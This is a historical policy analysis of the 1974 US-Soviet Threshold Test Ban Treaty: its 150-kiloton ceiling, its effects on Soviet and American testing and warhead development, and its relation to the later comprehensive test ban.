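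The summit created the need for some agreement. Kissinger joked when he briefed Nixon that the president would now have something to talk about in Moscow, and Kosygin told Nixon that a treaty would strengthen him with public opinion. Nixon was weeks from resigning over the Watergate scandal, so he had reason to listen. According to the National Security Archive, Moscow's insistence on a complete ban also meant that he had to accept some agreement. A single number was also quick to agree on. Lodal had recommended a threshold if politics required a proposal, because it would meet the least resistance.

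It is unclear how serious the Soviet offer of a full ban was. Moscow had earlier insisted that China join, it wanted to keep its peaceful nuclear explosions, and its own weapons ministries were asking for megaton tests. Lodal saw no sign that Soviet leaders were anxious for a full ban, and he advised Kissinger to gauge their interest by asking whether they would accept inspectors on their territory. If they would, he wrote, the United States should take the possibility much more seriously. In his account to the NSC, Kissinger did not mention asking this before the United States refused the offer.

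## What did the 150-kiloton ceiling stop, and what continued beneath it?

The ceiling took effect on 31 March 1976. It ended the very large underground explosions, which had released most of the energy in the Soviet tests of the early 1970s. Soviet tests then became more frequent, while American testing continued at a slowly falling rate until 1992. Both countries kept developing warheads, and the United States deployed some with yields two to three times the limit.

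### Counting the large tests

The best evidence on Soviet testing is an official list of 715 tests between 1949 and 1990, the Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy and Ministry of Defense's *Испытания ядерного оружия и ядерные взрывы в мирных целях СССР* ("Nuclear Weapon Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions of the USSR", 1996). For most underground weapon tests, the ministries published only a range of yields, such as 20 to 150 kilotons or 150 to 1,500. According to Columbia University's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, they gave exact yields only for the peaceful explosions and for 27 underground tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Because one range ends at 150 kilotons, we can still count the explosions that the ceiling would have forbidden.

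The result depends on what counts as one test. Soviet engineers often fired several nuclear charges at once, a practice Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues describe in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*, the Soviet Arctic test site. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* lists more than one charge in 145 of the 715 Soviet tests, compared with 63 of 1,054 American ones. Under the treaty, explosions within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometers across count as one test, and their yields are added together. Eight simultaneous 50-kiloton charges within that circle would therefore be one unlawful test of 400 kilotons.

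| Year | Soviet tests | Tests with a charge above 150 kt | Charges above 150 kt | Total yield (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 19 | 1 | 2 | 870 |
| 1970 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 2,510 |
| 1971 | 23 | 1 | 4 | 2,880 |
| 1972 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 1,620 |
| 1973 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 8,170 |
| 1974 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 3,610 |
| 1975 | 19 | 4 | 11 | 4,420 |
| 1976 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 520 |
| 1977 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 530 |
| 1978 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1,130 |
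| 1979 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1,410 |

The yearly test counts and total yields in the table are published figures, and the two columns between them are tallies of the individual entries. All the figures include explosions for peaceful purposes.

Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons in 1972–1976, and a Soviet negotiator counted 18 in 1969–1973. The entries for those periods add up to 25 and 19 charges above that yield. Both men seem to have counted charges rather than tests and left out one explosion at Semipalatinsk on 23 July 1973, which the ministries classed as development of a device for peaceful use. Under the treaty's definition of a test, the Soviet Union held 11 tests with at least one charge above the limit in 1972–1975, and eight in 1969–1973.

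The counts of American tests are harder to compare. Ifft gives at least 13 tests above 150 kilotons for 1972–1976, but one of them, Cannikin in Alaska, took place in 1971, which leaves at least 12. The Soviet negotiator gave seven for 1969–1973. If both counts are right and Cannikin is among the seven, at most six tests took place in 1972 and 1973, and at least six took place between January 1974 and March 1976. This would fit Nixon's instruction to finish essential tests above 100 kilotons before the treaty took effect.

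The Soviet Union used the 21 months before the ceiling took effect to test large charges. It exploded 25 of them in 1972–1975, 15 of those after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the treaty, including 11 in less than two months in the late summer and autumn of 1975.

The ceiling would have ruled out only about one in seven of the Soviet tests of 1972–1975, but those tests made up a much larger share of the total yield. The Soviet Union held nearly all of them at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site, which accounted for 93 percent of the energy that Soviet tests released in those four years. Three of the charges there exceeded 1,500 kilotons, ten times the limit. At Semipalatinsk only two charges exceeded 150 kilotons. One measured 165, and the other cannot have been much larger, since the ministries call the 165-kiloton explosion the most powerful underground one there.

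### More tests with less energy

The Soviet Union averaged 20 tests a year in 1970–1975 and 25 a year in 1977–1984. Excluding peaceful explosions, the average still rose from about 15 to about 17. Between the two periods, the energy released in a typical year fell from about 3,900 kilotons to about 900.

Much of the testing moved to Semipalatinsk. In the six years from 1970 to 1975, the Soviet Union held 15 tests there whose largest charge was between 20 and 150 kilotons. In the eight years from 1977 to 1984, it held 47. The average yearly yield at the site rose from about 260 kilotons to about 650. Some of this increase might have happened without the treaty, because Soviet designers were arming a new generation of missiles. But one would expect this pattern if they had replaced a few huge tests with many medium-sized ones.

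The Soviet Union also tested close to the 150-kiloton ceiling. It held one test at Novaya Zemlya in each of 1980, 1981 and 1987, firing several charges together each time. The published totals for the site in those years, rounded to the nearest ten kilotons, are 130, 140 and 150.

In their March 1974 memo to Kissinger, *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected the Soviet Union, but not the United States, to test as near the threshold as possible. According to the National Academies, however, the American weapons laboratories also wanted to do so. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) plot the yields of American tests in 1980–1984 and find one cluster at 5 to 15 kilotons and another at the upper end of the range, which they attribute to the treaty.

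American testing was already declining before the treaty. It averaged 43 tests a year in the 1960s, 23 in the 1970s and 17 in the 1980s (Norris and Cochran, *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, 1994). The official list of American tests is the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2000). The treaty's promise to keep the number of tests "to a minimum" had no visible effect on Soviet testing and at most a slight effect on American testing.

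The Soviet Union held between 19 and 27 tests a year from 1980 to 1984. It held ten in 1985 before Mikhail Gorbachev's government stopped testing for 18 months. It then held 23 in 1987, 16 in 1988, seven in 1989 and one, its last, in October 1990. The halts were political decisions, and the 1974 treaty did not require them.

Peaceful explosions continued too. The Soviet Union carried out about 75 of its 124 after the ceiling took effect, to make underground storage cavities, study the earth's crust and increase the flow of oil, among other purposes. The largest of these, in 1978, released 103 kilotons. Under the companion treaty of 1976, groups of peaceful explosions had a looser limit than groups of weapon tests. Ifft explains that a peaceful group could total 1,500 kilotons as long as no single explosion exceeded 150. That allowance was meant for digging canals, but by then neither government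 had much interest in such projects.

It is less certain that both sides always stayed under the limit. The official Soviet list shows no explosion above 150 kilotons after 1975, but the ministries that compiled it had run the tests. Ifft wrote that nobody outside knew whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States had done so by accident. The American accusations of cheating rested partly on a method that overestimated Soviet yields. The hard rock at the Soviet site absorbed less of the blast than the softer rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger tremor. British seismologists allowed for this better and estimated lower yields, which the Americans accepted as more accurate after years of argument. Even if a few tests went somewhat over the limit, the fall in total yield was too large for such small breaches to offset.

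### New warheads above the limit

The ceiling limited test explosions but not the yield of the warheads that either country could build. A designer who wanted a 400-kiloton warhead could still develop it, but could no longer explode it at full power to prove that it worked. Instead, the laboratory could explode a reduced-yield version and use calculations and earlier, larger tests to estimate how the full-yield warhead would perform. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt predicted that a threshold would "inhibit, but not prevent" improvements in weapons above it.

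The United States went on to deploy warheads with yields above 150 kilotons. By public estimates, the warhead on the MX, a land-based missile that entered service in 1986, yields about 300 kilotons, and the one on the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile that entered service in 1990, yields about 475. The treaty ruled out full-yield tests of either warhead after March 1976, so the laboratories had to certify the finished designs using tests below 150 kilotons, calculation, and experience gained before the deadline.

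This was easier because the ceiling did not limit the number of tests. According to von Hippel and colleagues, even a modestly improved version of an existing warhead typically needed about ten tests before the United States would certify it for deployment. With about 17 tests a year in the 1980s, the country could use ten on one design and still have some left for others. Unlike the ceiling, a quota on tests would have forced the laboratories to choose between projects.

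The designers lost some certainty because they could not observe a new large warhead at full power, and a calculation that is slightly wrong at 100 kilotons may be more wrong at 400. The treaty had only two members and no provision for others to join, and those two had exploded more large devices than any other country. The same limit would have been a serious handicap for a country with no experience of large explosions.

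The ceiling also came too late for its most valuable purpose. American officials had once hoped that a threshold would prevent the Soviet Union from developing compact, accurate warheads that could destroy American missiles in their silos. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger that this advantage had probably gone. The Soviet Union was already developing missiles that carried several relatively small warheads each, and had probably tested the warheads, given how long it takes to set up production. With more warheads and better accuracy, those designs could threaten the silos even if they were not ideal for attacking them.

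The official Russian assessment was more negative. Viktor Mikhailov, the minister for atomic energy, wrote in the preface to the 1996 list that moratoria and new treaty limits had usually done serious harm to Soviet testing, and that recovery had taken extraordinary effort. He meant all the restrictions since 1958, including the end of atmospheric tests, and did not single out the 1974 ceiling. He was also defending his own ministry's record. Still, moving a program from megaton explosions to groups of smaller ones must have taken money and time.

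### Reliability tests and effects tests

Weapon scientists also tested to investigate faults in warheads already in the arsenal and to see whether equipment such as missile parts would survive a nuclear explosion. The ceiling did little to restrict either kind of test. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected both to continue under any of the three thresholds they considered, including one that would permit explosions of only 2 to 20 kilotons.

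Few American tests were for reliability. Von Hippel and colleagues report that between 1970 and 1985 the United States justified only eight underground explosions by the need to correct defects in its stockpile. They estimate that it held about eight more to find out how serious suspected defects were. Reliability tests therefore accounted for about one of the roughly 20 tests the country held each year. Laboratories found most faults by taking warheads apart and inspecting them, since it would have taken a great many random test explosions to give any statistical confidence in the thousands of weapons in the arsenal.

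Tests of weapons effects did not need high yields either, because equipment can be placed closer to a smaller explosion. The radiation 40 meters from a one-kiloton test is about as intense as the radiation 500 meters from a 150-kiloton one. Smaller tests are also cheaper, and the United States already conducted most of its effects tests at low yields.

### Accuracy and the demand for large yields

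By the 1970s the armed forces had less use for megaton warheads than in the 1950s, because their missiles had become more accurate. A missile that might land a kilometer or more from its target needed an enormous explosion to be sure of destroying it.

Improving a missile's accuracy does much more to destroy a hardened target than raising its yield by the same factor. The distance at which a blast will destroy such a target grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so halving a missile's typical miss distance improves its chance of success as much as multiplying its yield by eight. A 150-kiloton warhead that lands twice as close to a silo as a 1,200-kiloton warhead is therefore about as effective against it. Engineers could improve guidance without any nuclear tests, as Lodal had pointed out to Kissinger. Smaller warheads also weigh less, and a missile can carry several of them to different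 targets.

The Soviet negotiator who counted the large tests believed that both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads by the early 1970s. Ifft writes that tests of several megatons no longer seemed necessary. The ceiling was therefore easiest to accept at the yields where its effect was most visible.

Demand for yields just above the ceiling had not disappeared, as the MX and Trident II warheads show. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt warned that a threshold would hinder the United States if it wanted a major capability against hardened targets. In 1987 the Department of Energy argued that because the Soviet Union had spent heavily on hardening its targets, the United States needed warheads with the most yield for their weight to destroy them without excessive damage to the surroundings. In the department's view, the Soviet Union could do without testing more easily,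 because its larger missiles could carry older, heavier and simpler designs.

According to the National Academies, some critics thought the ceiling restricted American testing for no serious gain in arms control, while some supporters of a complete ban thought 150 kilotons was so high as to be meaningless. Ifft calls the ceiling a real constraint, citing the number of earlier tests that had exceeded it. Ifft is right about the explosions, since a program that had released several megatons a year shrank to less than one megaton. But the supporters of a complete ban have the better case on warheads, because both countries' laboratories kept working on new designs and the treaty only barred them from testing the largest ones at full yield.

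### The proposal for a one-kiloton ceiling

Members of Congress were already interested in a much lower limit when von Hippel and colleagues published their proposal in 1987. In August 1986 the House of Representatives had voted to withhold money for American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also stopped such tests and cooperated in setting up seismic stations on its territory. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the measure, but the House passed it again in May 1987. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a version that also allowed a small quota of tests up to 15 kilotons.

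Better detection had made these ideas more practical. The Soviet Union had long refused seismic monitoring stations on its territory, but in July 1986 it let a private American group set up three around its main test site. Von Hippel and colleagues cite a consensus among experts that 25 to 30 well-placed stations in each country could reliably detect and identify explosions of a few kilotons, even if the tester muffled them in a cavern. Some seismologists thought that high-frequency instruments might lower that threshold below one kiloton.

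Under the proposal, each country could still hold any number of tests below one kiloton, plus about one test a year at 5 to 15 kilotons. The authors chose the quota to match the actual rate of reliability tests, and the yields because nearly all the reliability problems the laboratories had reported could be examined at that size. They expected the limit to stop countries from developing new kinds of nuclear weapon with yields above a few kilotons.

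A government could spend its yearly quota on new weapons instead of reliability. The authors thought this might allow slow progress on designs of up to perhaps 30 kilotons, but certifying a modest improvement took about ten tests, or about a decade at one test a year. The quota needed a ceiling because designers could otherwise have made each permitted test as large as they wished. The one-kiloton ceiling needed the quota because it would otherwise have ended the kind of reliability test that opponents of a ban said they needed.

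The weapons laboratories had argued for continued testing in the years before the article appeared. Paul Robinson, a senior official at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Congress in 1985 that research, development and testing were essential as long as the country relied on nuclear deterrence. He argued that Soviet targets were changing, that the United States might need new weapons against mobile missiles and deeply buried command posts, and that it could not validate such weapons without tests. Paul Brown of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote in 1986 that more than a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had developed reliability problems, and that nuclear tests had helped find or correct three-quarters of those.

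Brown's figures are about faults in designs and do not show how many explosions a country needs to maintain an arsenal that it has already tested thoroughly. Two former weapon designers disagreed about this, and each answered the other at least once. Jack Rosengren published a set of past faults as evidence that testing had to continue. Ray Kidder reviewed the cases and concluded that none showed that tests were necessary to maintain confidence in existing, well-tested weapons. Von Hippel and colleagues concede that outsiders could not settle the matter, because the laboratories had declassified only fragments of the evidence. This is one reason they proposed a quota for reliability tests instead of insisting that such tests were unnecessary.

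A quota could not address Robinson's argument, because the proposal was meant to prevent the new weapons he wanted. Supporters of new weapons believed that continued improvement discouraged the Soviet Union from taking risks. Richard Wagner, a Defense Department official, told Congress in 1983 that the United States had to keep Soviet leaders feeling inferior, and that advanced warhead technology helped to do so. Opponents thought that weapons designed to destroy the other side's missiles would tempt both countries to strike first in a crisis. They also believed that even one-tenth of the existing arsenals would deter an attack. Supporters would therefore see a one-kiloton ceiling's limits on new weapons as a serious loss, while opponents would see them as its main benefit.

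Under such a low limit, designers could still have developed unusual weapons of less than a kiloton and studied physics that might help them build larger ones if the treaty collapsed. Richard Garwin, a physicist and longtime government adviser on nuclear weapons, wanted to permit only nuclear energy releases small enough to take place safely inside an occupied building. Yields near one kiloton would also have been difficult to measure, and von Hippel and colleagues warned of serious disputes unless the two countries agreed on monitoring inside their borders and on how each side could arrange its tests.

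The Soviet Union conducted 139 nuclear tests in 1977–1984, not counting industrial explosions, and at least 58 of them included a charge above 20 kilotons. The 150-kiloton ceiling allowed all of them. A 20-kiloton limit would have stopped those 58, and a 1-kiloton limit would also have stopped many of the other 81, though the published yield ranges are too wide to show how many.

Some senior figures from the laboratories had suggested how low a limit would have to be to stop improvement. Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, wrote in 1977 that testing below 5 or 10 kilotons could do little to improve, rather than maintain, the country's strategic position. Harold Brown, a former director of Livermore and former secretary of defense, endorsed a limit of 5 kilotons in 1986. By Agnew's estimate, the 1974 ceiling was at least 15 times too high to stop the two countries from improving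 their strategic weapons.

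## Did the ceiling delay a complete test ban or help to bring one?

The treaty that bans all nuclear explosions came twenty-two years after the 1974 treaty. In the 1970s, American critics made opposite predictions about the ceiling. Supporters of testing feared that one limit would lead to lower ones until no testing remained. Arms control advocates feared that the ceiling would distract from a complete ban, because governments would present it as progress and tests beneath it would become respectable. Ifft, who helped to negotiate the treaty, later wrote that history had proved both sides "partly right and partly wrong". Events in 1975 and the late 1980s give some support to the advocates' prediction. But the ceiling did not lead to lower limits. It stayed at 150 kilotons until both countries stopped testing, for reasons that had little to do with the treaty.

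Like the testers, the treaty's American supporters expected the threshold to lead to a complete ban, but they welcomed that prospect. According to the National Academies, they hoped to lower the threshold and eventually replace it with a complete ban as the two countries gained confidence in the agreement. Advocates of an immediate ban replied that a threshold would be hard to remove once it was in a treaty.

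### The pause of 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already stopped all testing once. At the end of March 1958, after a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced a halt and called on the West to follow. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that Eisenhower offered a one-year halt the day after the scientists finished. All three governments rushed through a last round of tests before talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

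The pause rested on public statements, with no treaty or inspectors. While it lasted, American scientists reported that a country could weaken the tremor from an explosion by a factor of 100 or more by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Soviet delegates dismissed this as an attempt to prevent agreement, while American opponents of a ban called it proof that nobody could verify one. The Pentagon kept pressing for new tests.

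In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to announce any test in advance. The Soviet Union had said it would not resume testing unless the West did. When France, an American ally, began testing in February 1960, Moscow called the French tests a cover for Western ones. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it began within two days.

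A working group told President Carter in 1977 that the American weapons program had declined so far during the 1958–61 testing pause that well over a year passed before the country could hold a significant development test (*Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian). This experience made the armed forces wary of any halt. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty only after Kennedy's administration agreed to four conditions: a continuing program of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of other countries.

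### After 1963

The 1963 treaty is a stronger example than the 1974 one of a partial limit diverting effort from a complete ban. Burr and Montford write that it helped the two superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests "a routine event". It also removed the fallout that had alarmed the public, and the National Academies conclude that because public pressure faded, there was little serious effort toward a full ban for the next 14 years. By 1977 the United States had held more than 480 underground weapon tests since the treaty, about 300 of them below 10 kilotons.

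*The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) describes a 1965 paper in which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency compared a full ban with a threshold at magnitude 4.75. The agency thought a full ban would do much more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It thought a threshold would be "discriminatory in favor of the existing nuclear powers", which had years of testing experience, and would be a weaker technical obstacle to a country trying to build its first bomb. When the agency's director nevertheless proposed a threshold in 1966, the Atomic Energy Commission objected that it would seriously restrict testing. President Johnson never gave the idea serious attention.

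The argument about discrimination became more important after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised in the treaty not to acquire them, and all parties, including the nuclear powers, promised to negotiate in good faith toward an early end to the nuclear arms race. The preamble also recalled the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests. Many governments therefore regarded a full test ban as something the nuclear powers owed them.

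Some senators made a similar complaint. In 1973 Edmund Muskie, who chaired the Senate's arms control subcommittee, said in the Congressional Record that none of the promises had produced a concrete achievement and that underground testing went on "unimpeded". His subcommittee had held hearings on a full ban in 1971 and 1972. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *To Promote Negotiations for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1973) records another hearing, in May 1973, on a resolution calling on Nixon to pursue a ban. Nixon's officials had also reviewed the case for a full ban, but they canceled the meeting planned for June 1972 to discuss the review.

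### The argument in Geneva

At the 25-nation disarmament conference in Geneva in the summer of 1974, Inga Thorsson of Sweden criticized the new treaty, arguing that its ceiling would have affected only 10 percent of American tests and 20 percent of Soviet ones. Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet delegate, answered that these were substantial figures, and that the principle mattered more because nobody had limited underground tests before. He called the treaty an important step toward a complete ban, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Fiftieth Meeting* (1974).

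Five days later Thorsson read Roshchin one of his own speeches. In 1971 he had told the same conference that a threshold would encourage smaller explosions, which would "become, as it were, legalized". He had also said that it would not improve the prospects of a full ban and would stimulate work on better warheads. Thorsson said she agreed with every word. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1974) also gives her technical objection. An American expert had told the delegates a year earlier that designers could use small tests to develop larger devices, and that this was not unusual. Sweden therefore thought that a 150-kiloton limit did not seriously restrict weapon development and was far above what monitoring required.

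Mexico's Alfonso García Robles doubted the promise of further talks. In 1963 the nuclear powers had declared their determination to end all tests, and eleven years later they had not done so. He noted that on the day of the signing in Moscow, the American secretary of defense had said that people hoping for a full ban might "wait eternally". García Robles called the measures meretricious and predicted that the two countries would use the months before March 1976 to race through their largest tests, which the Soviet Union did.

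Yugoslavia's delegate complained that agreements of this kind let the arms race continue "in relative immunity". He warned that some countries would build their own weapons if the nuclear powers did not move faster.

Japan was more hopeful. Its delegate called the treaty a modest step forward and asked the two powers to lower the limit and open the agreement to other countries. He pointed out that they had agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of selected past tests. This would help each side estimate the yields of the other's tests from seismic signals, so he believed the treaty already provided the means to lower the limit.

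His argument was the best case for the ceiling as a step toward a ban. But the two governments had agreed to exchange the data only when they ratified the treaty, so for nearly 15 years they observed the limit without the measures that were supposed to build confidence in it. Without the data, critics accused the Soviet Union of cheating and used the treaty to argue against further limits. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) recalled that many people had hailed the agreement as a first step toward a complete ban, and presented it as a warning against signing before verification was secure. It also objected to the ceiling itself, which it said had forced designers to use older warhead designs for the MX and Trident II missiles.

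Critics of the two powers kept raising the question of a complete ban. At review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and 1980, leading non-nuclear countries attacked them for failing to make progress on a ban. In 1976, New Zealand's delegate at the United Nations reported widespread concern that side issues were distracting the Geneva conference from its priorities, above all a complete test ban.

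### Did the treaties legitimize peaceful explosions?

The companion treaty of 1976 permitted peaceful nuclear explosions under its own rules. Advocates of a full ban complained that this created another obstacle, because a government with a treaty right to dig canals with nuclear devices would be reluctant to give up that right. They also feared that the treaty would encourage other countries to take an interest in such explosions. India had described its first nuclear test, in May 1974, as a peaceful explosion, and the treaty made that description easier to defend by treating such explosions as normal.

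Part of this charge appears in a 1975 White House memorandum, in which Lodal told Kissinger that Igor Morokhov, the chief Soviet negotiator, was making surprising concessions in the talks on the companion treaty. Lodal suspected that Morokhov wanted an agreement that would legitimize the Soviet program and protect it from opponents at home. Members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had openly opposed one of Morokhov's colleagues on the subject at a recent international meeting.

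Not every non-nuclear country objected to peaceful explosions. Yugoslavia wanted an international conference to draw up rules for them, so that poorer countries could share the benefits the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised. It complained that the nuclear powers were keeping the technology to themselves.

Peaceful explosions were a smaller obstacle to a full ban than critics feared. The full-ban treaty that the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations in November 1976 still did not cover them, but a year later Brezhnev offered to suspend them as part of a ban. The Soviet program continued into the late 1980s because no ban came into force.

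### A full ban in five to ten years

The same 1975 memorandum contains the clearest evidence that the White House considered turning the ceiling into a ban. The talks on peaceful explosions were going faster than expected, and Lodal warned Kissinger that the threshold treaty might be ready for the Senate later that year. Kissinger could submit it as it stood or "enhance" it, either by committing the two countries to follow-on talks about a full ban or by including terms that led to one, perhaps five to ten years later.

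Lodal expected the Senate would probably approve the existing treaty, but only after a considerable fight. Opponents would argue that such a high threshold worked against real arms control and that the companion treaty legitimized peaceful explosions. He thought that adding steps toward a ban would make the treaty much more attractive to Congress and the public. He also saw some long-term military value in a ban, because it would slowly reduce each side's confidence that it could win by striking first.

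He listed four problems. A ban that allowed peaceful explosions would be "a sham". The United States could detect very little below 5 to 10 kilotons. France and China were still testing, and the Soviet Union wanted wording aimed at them. If Washington reopened the question of a full ban before finishing the threshold treaty, Moscow would have another reason to doubt that American policy was consistent.

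Lodal still thought a deal was possible. The Soviet Union would have to drop the wording against France and China, give up peaceful explosions and help the Americans tell small tests from earthquakes. In return, the United States would probably have to join it in an effort against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kissinger marked the memorandum to show that he wanted a discussion and a thorough analysis. The treaty on peaceful explosions that followed in May 1976 contained no timetable for a ban.

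The best evidence that the ceiling diverted effort from a complete ban is that Lodal saw a possible agreement but hesitated, and one of his four reasons was that the ceiling was unfinished. The other three reasons would have existed without a ceiling. Nixon had also refused Brezhnev's request in 1974 for a deadline on a full ban, which would have removed the need to enhance anything.

### Carter's talks

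Carter wanted an early end to testing and, according to the National Security Archive (2013), considered a threshold irrelevant. Five days after he took office in January 1977, he ordered a study of a full ban. The resulting paper concluded from the ceiling that the Soviet Union could be expected to use every limit to the full, as it was doing with the 150 kilotons, but noted that the Americans had no evidence that it had grossly violated an arms agreement. Any test under a full ban would be a gross violation, and according to the paper, Soviet leaders would take that risk only for an urgent reason.

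The paper also showed why people in the weapons program disliked a sudden stop. An immediate ban would prevent much of the planned improvement in battlefield weapons. One more year of testing would let the laboratories complete part of that work, and some of the long-range weapons would need two years. The officials agreed that confidence in the reliability of existing warheads would decline only slightly over about five years, but they disagreed about the longer term. Many weapon designers expected a nearly complete loss of confidence after 20 years, while others replied that the United States had never seriously tried to maintain its weapons without tests.

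One suggested compromise was to define a "test" so that very small explosions did not count. The working group objected that at the larger of the yields under discussion, such a treaty should be called a threshold ban. The treaty would also do less to discourage other countries from building weapons if they saw that testing would continue. The group thought that a full ban might attract countries that had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including South Africa, Spain, Turkey and Egypt.

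The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in Geneva in the fall of 1977 and soon settled several old disputes. They planned a ban on weapon tests in every environment, open to all countries, with a halt to peaceful nuclear explosions for as long as the ban lasted. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have ten unattended seismic stations on their territory. A country that suspected a test could ask for an inspection, and the other side would have to agree or explain its refusal. The Americans accepted this Soviet approach because they had concluded that no guilty government would admit inspectors, even if a treaty required it to.

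The planned comprehensive ban would reportedly have lasted only three years. Its short duration postponed the questions of peaceful explosions and whether France and China had to join, and it reassured American officers who wanted to be able to test again. In this report's terms, it would have been a verified pause, with no agreement on what would happen when it ended.

The talks slowed because Carter was giving priority to SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. He needed senior officers to support it in the Senate, and many of them worried about a test ban, which the weapons laboratories strongly opposed. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter suspended the effort to ratify SALT II, and the prospects for a test ban also disappeared. The talks adjourned after Reagan's election in 1980.

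The ceiling had no visible part in this failure, and the same priorities held it back too. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the two threshold treaties in the summer of 1977 (*Threshold test ban and peaceful nuclear explosion treaties*, 1977), but Carter did not want to endanger SALT II or a full ban for the sake of a marginal agreement that both countries were already observing.

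### Reagan's step-by-step offer

Reagan's administration formally opposed a full ban for the time being, which no administration since Eisenhower's had done. It kept the ban as a long-term goal but said the country needed tests to develop new warheads and check existing ones. In December 1982 the United States cast the only vote against a United Nations resolution calling for steps toward negotiations, which passed 111 to 1 with 35 abstentions.

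The Reagan administration demanded stronger verification instead of ratifying the threshold treaty. The Soviet Union refused to renegotiate a text that both countries' leaders had signed. In January 1984, Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit. Moscow denied the charge, and several American scientists publicly questioned it.

By then, supporters of a full ban had made ratifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which many of them had dismissed as a diversion, the first half of their own program. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* (1985) attacked a House proposal that called on Reagan to submit the two threshold treaties for ratification and to begin negotiating a full ban with the Soviet Union.

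Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests and was pressing for a full ban. In 1986, Reagan proposed that the two countries first solve the verification problems of the 1974 and 1976 treaties. The United States would then negotiate a "step-by-step program" toward "limiting and ultimately ending nuclear testing". Gorbachev agreed to this sequence.

The first step took four years. Soviet scientists monitored a test in Nevada in August 1988, and Americans monitored one in Kazakhstan the next month, to try out measuring yield with a cable buried near the explosion. Both governments were satisfied, and the improved treaties entered into force in December 1990. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, never moved on to a lower limit.

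Here the administration did use the ceiling as a reason for delay. The cable method was designed to show whether a large, announced explosion had exceeded 150 kilotons. A full ban required ways to find small, hidden explosions, and the cable could not do that. But the administration had opposed a full ban since 1982, so the ceiling gave it a better-sounding answer to Gorbachev without changing its policy. Without the treaty, the administration would probably have refused in some other way.

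### How the testing stopped

Testing ended quickly after the Cold War. A mass movement in Kazakhstan had been protesting against the Soviet test site there since 1989, and the republic closed the site in August 1991. In October Gorbachev announced a halt to all Soviet tests, which Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, later extended. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

Congress responded that fall by attaching limits on nuclear testing to a spending bill. The law, often called the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment after its Senate sponsors, prohibited American tests until July 1993. It then allowed at most 15 tests, mainly to make warheads safer, through the end of September 1996, with no more than five in any one year. After that, it prohibited tests unless another country tested. Bush signed the law on 2 October 1992, nine days after the last American nuclear test to date.

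The law contained a pause, a quota and a ban with an escape clause. It gave the weapons laboratories the time and the few more tests they had said they needed, but it also set a deadline for ending tests, which the 1974 treaty lacked. The laboratories never used the quota, because President Clinton decided in July 1993 to extend the pause.

Negotiations on a worldwide treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term was due to expire the next year, which gave the non-nuclear countries leverage they had not had in 1974. In May 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers agreed to complete a test ban by 1996. France and China continued testing into 1996.

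Carter's negotiators had put off the question of whether to allow small explosions, and it now came up again. Some officials in the nuclear countries wanted to exempt tests below a low yield, which would have made the new treaty another ceiling. In August 1995 Clinton decided that the United States would seek a ban on any nuclear explosion, however small, and the other nuclear powers eventually accepted this. India blocked the finished text in Geneva, partly because it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes.

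### What the ceiling contributed

None of the decisive moves toward a complete ban in 1991–1996 used the 1974 treaty. Gorbachev halted Soviet testing unilaterally, Congress limited the number of US tests and set a date for ending them without lowering the yield limit, and the 1996 test ban treaty had a separate text and many more parties. Since no other country could join the 1974 treaty, it could not have become a worldwide ban.

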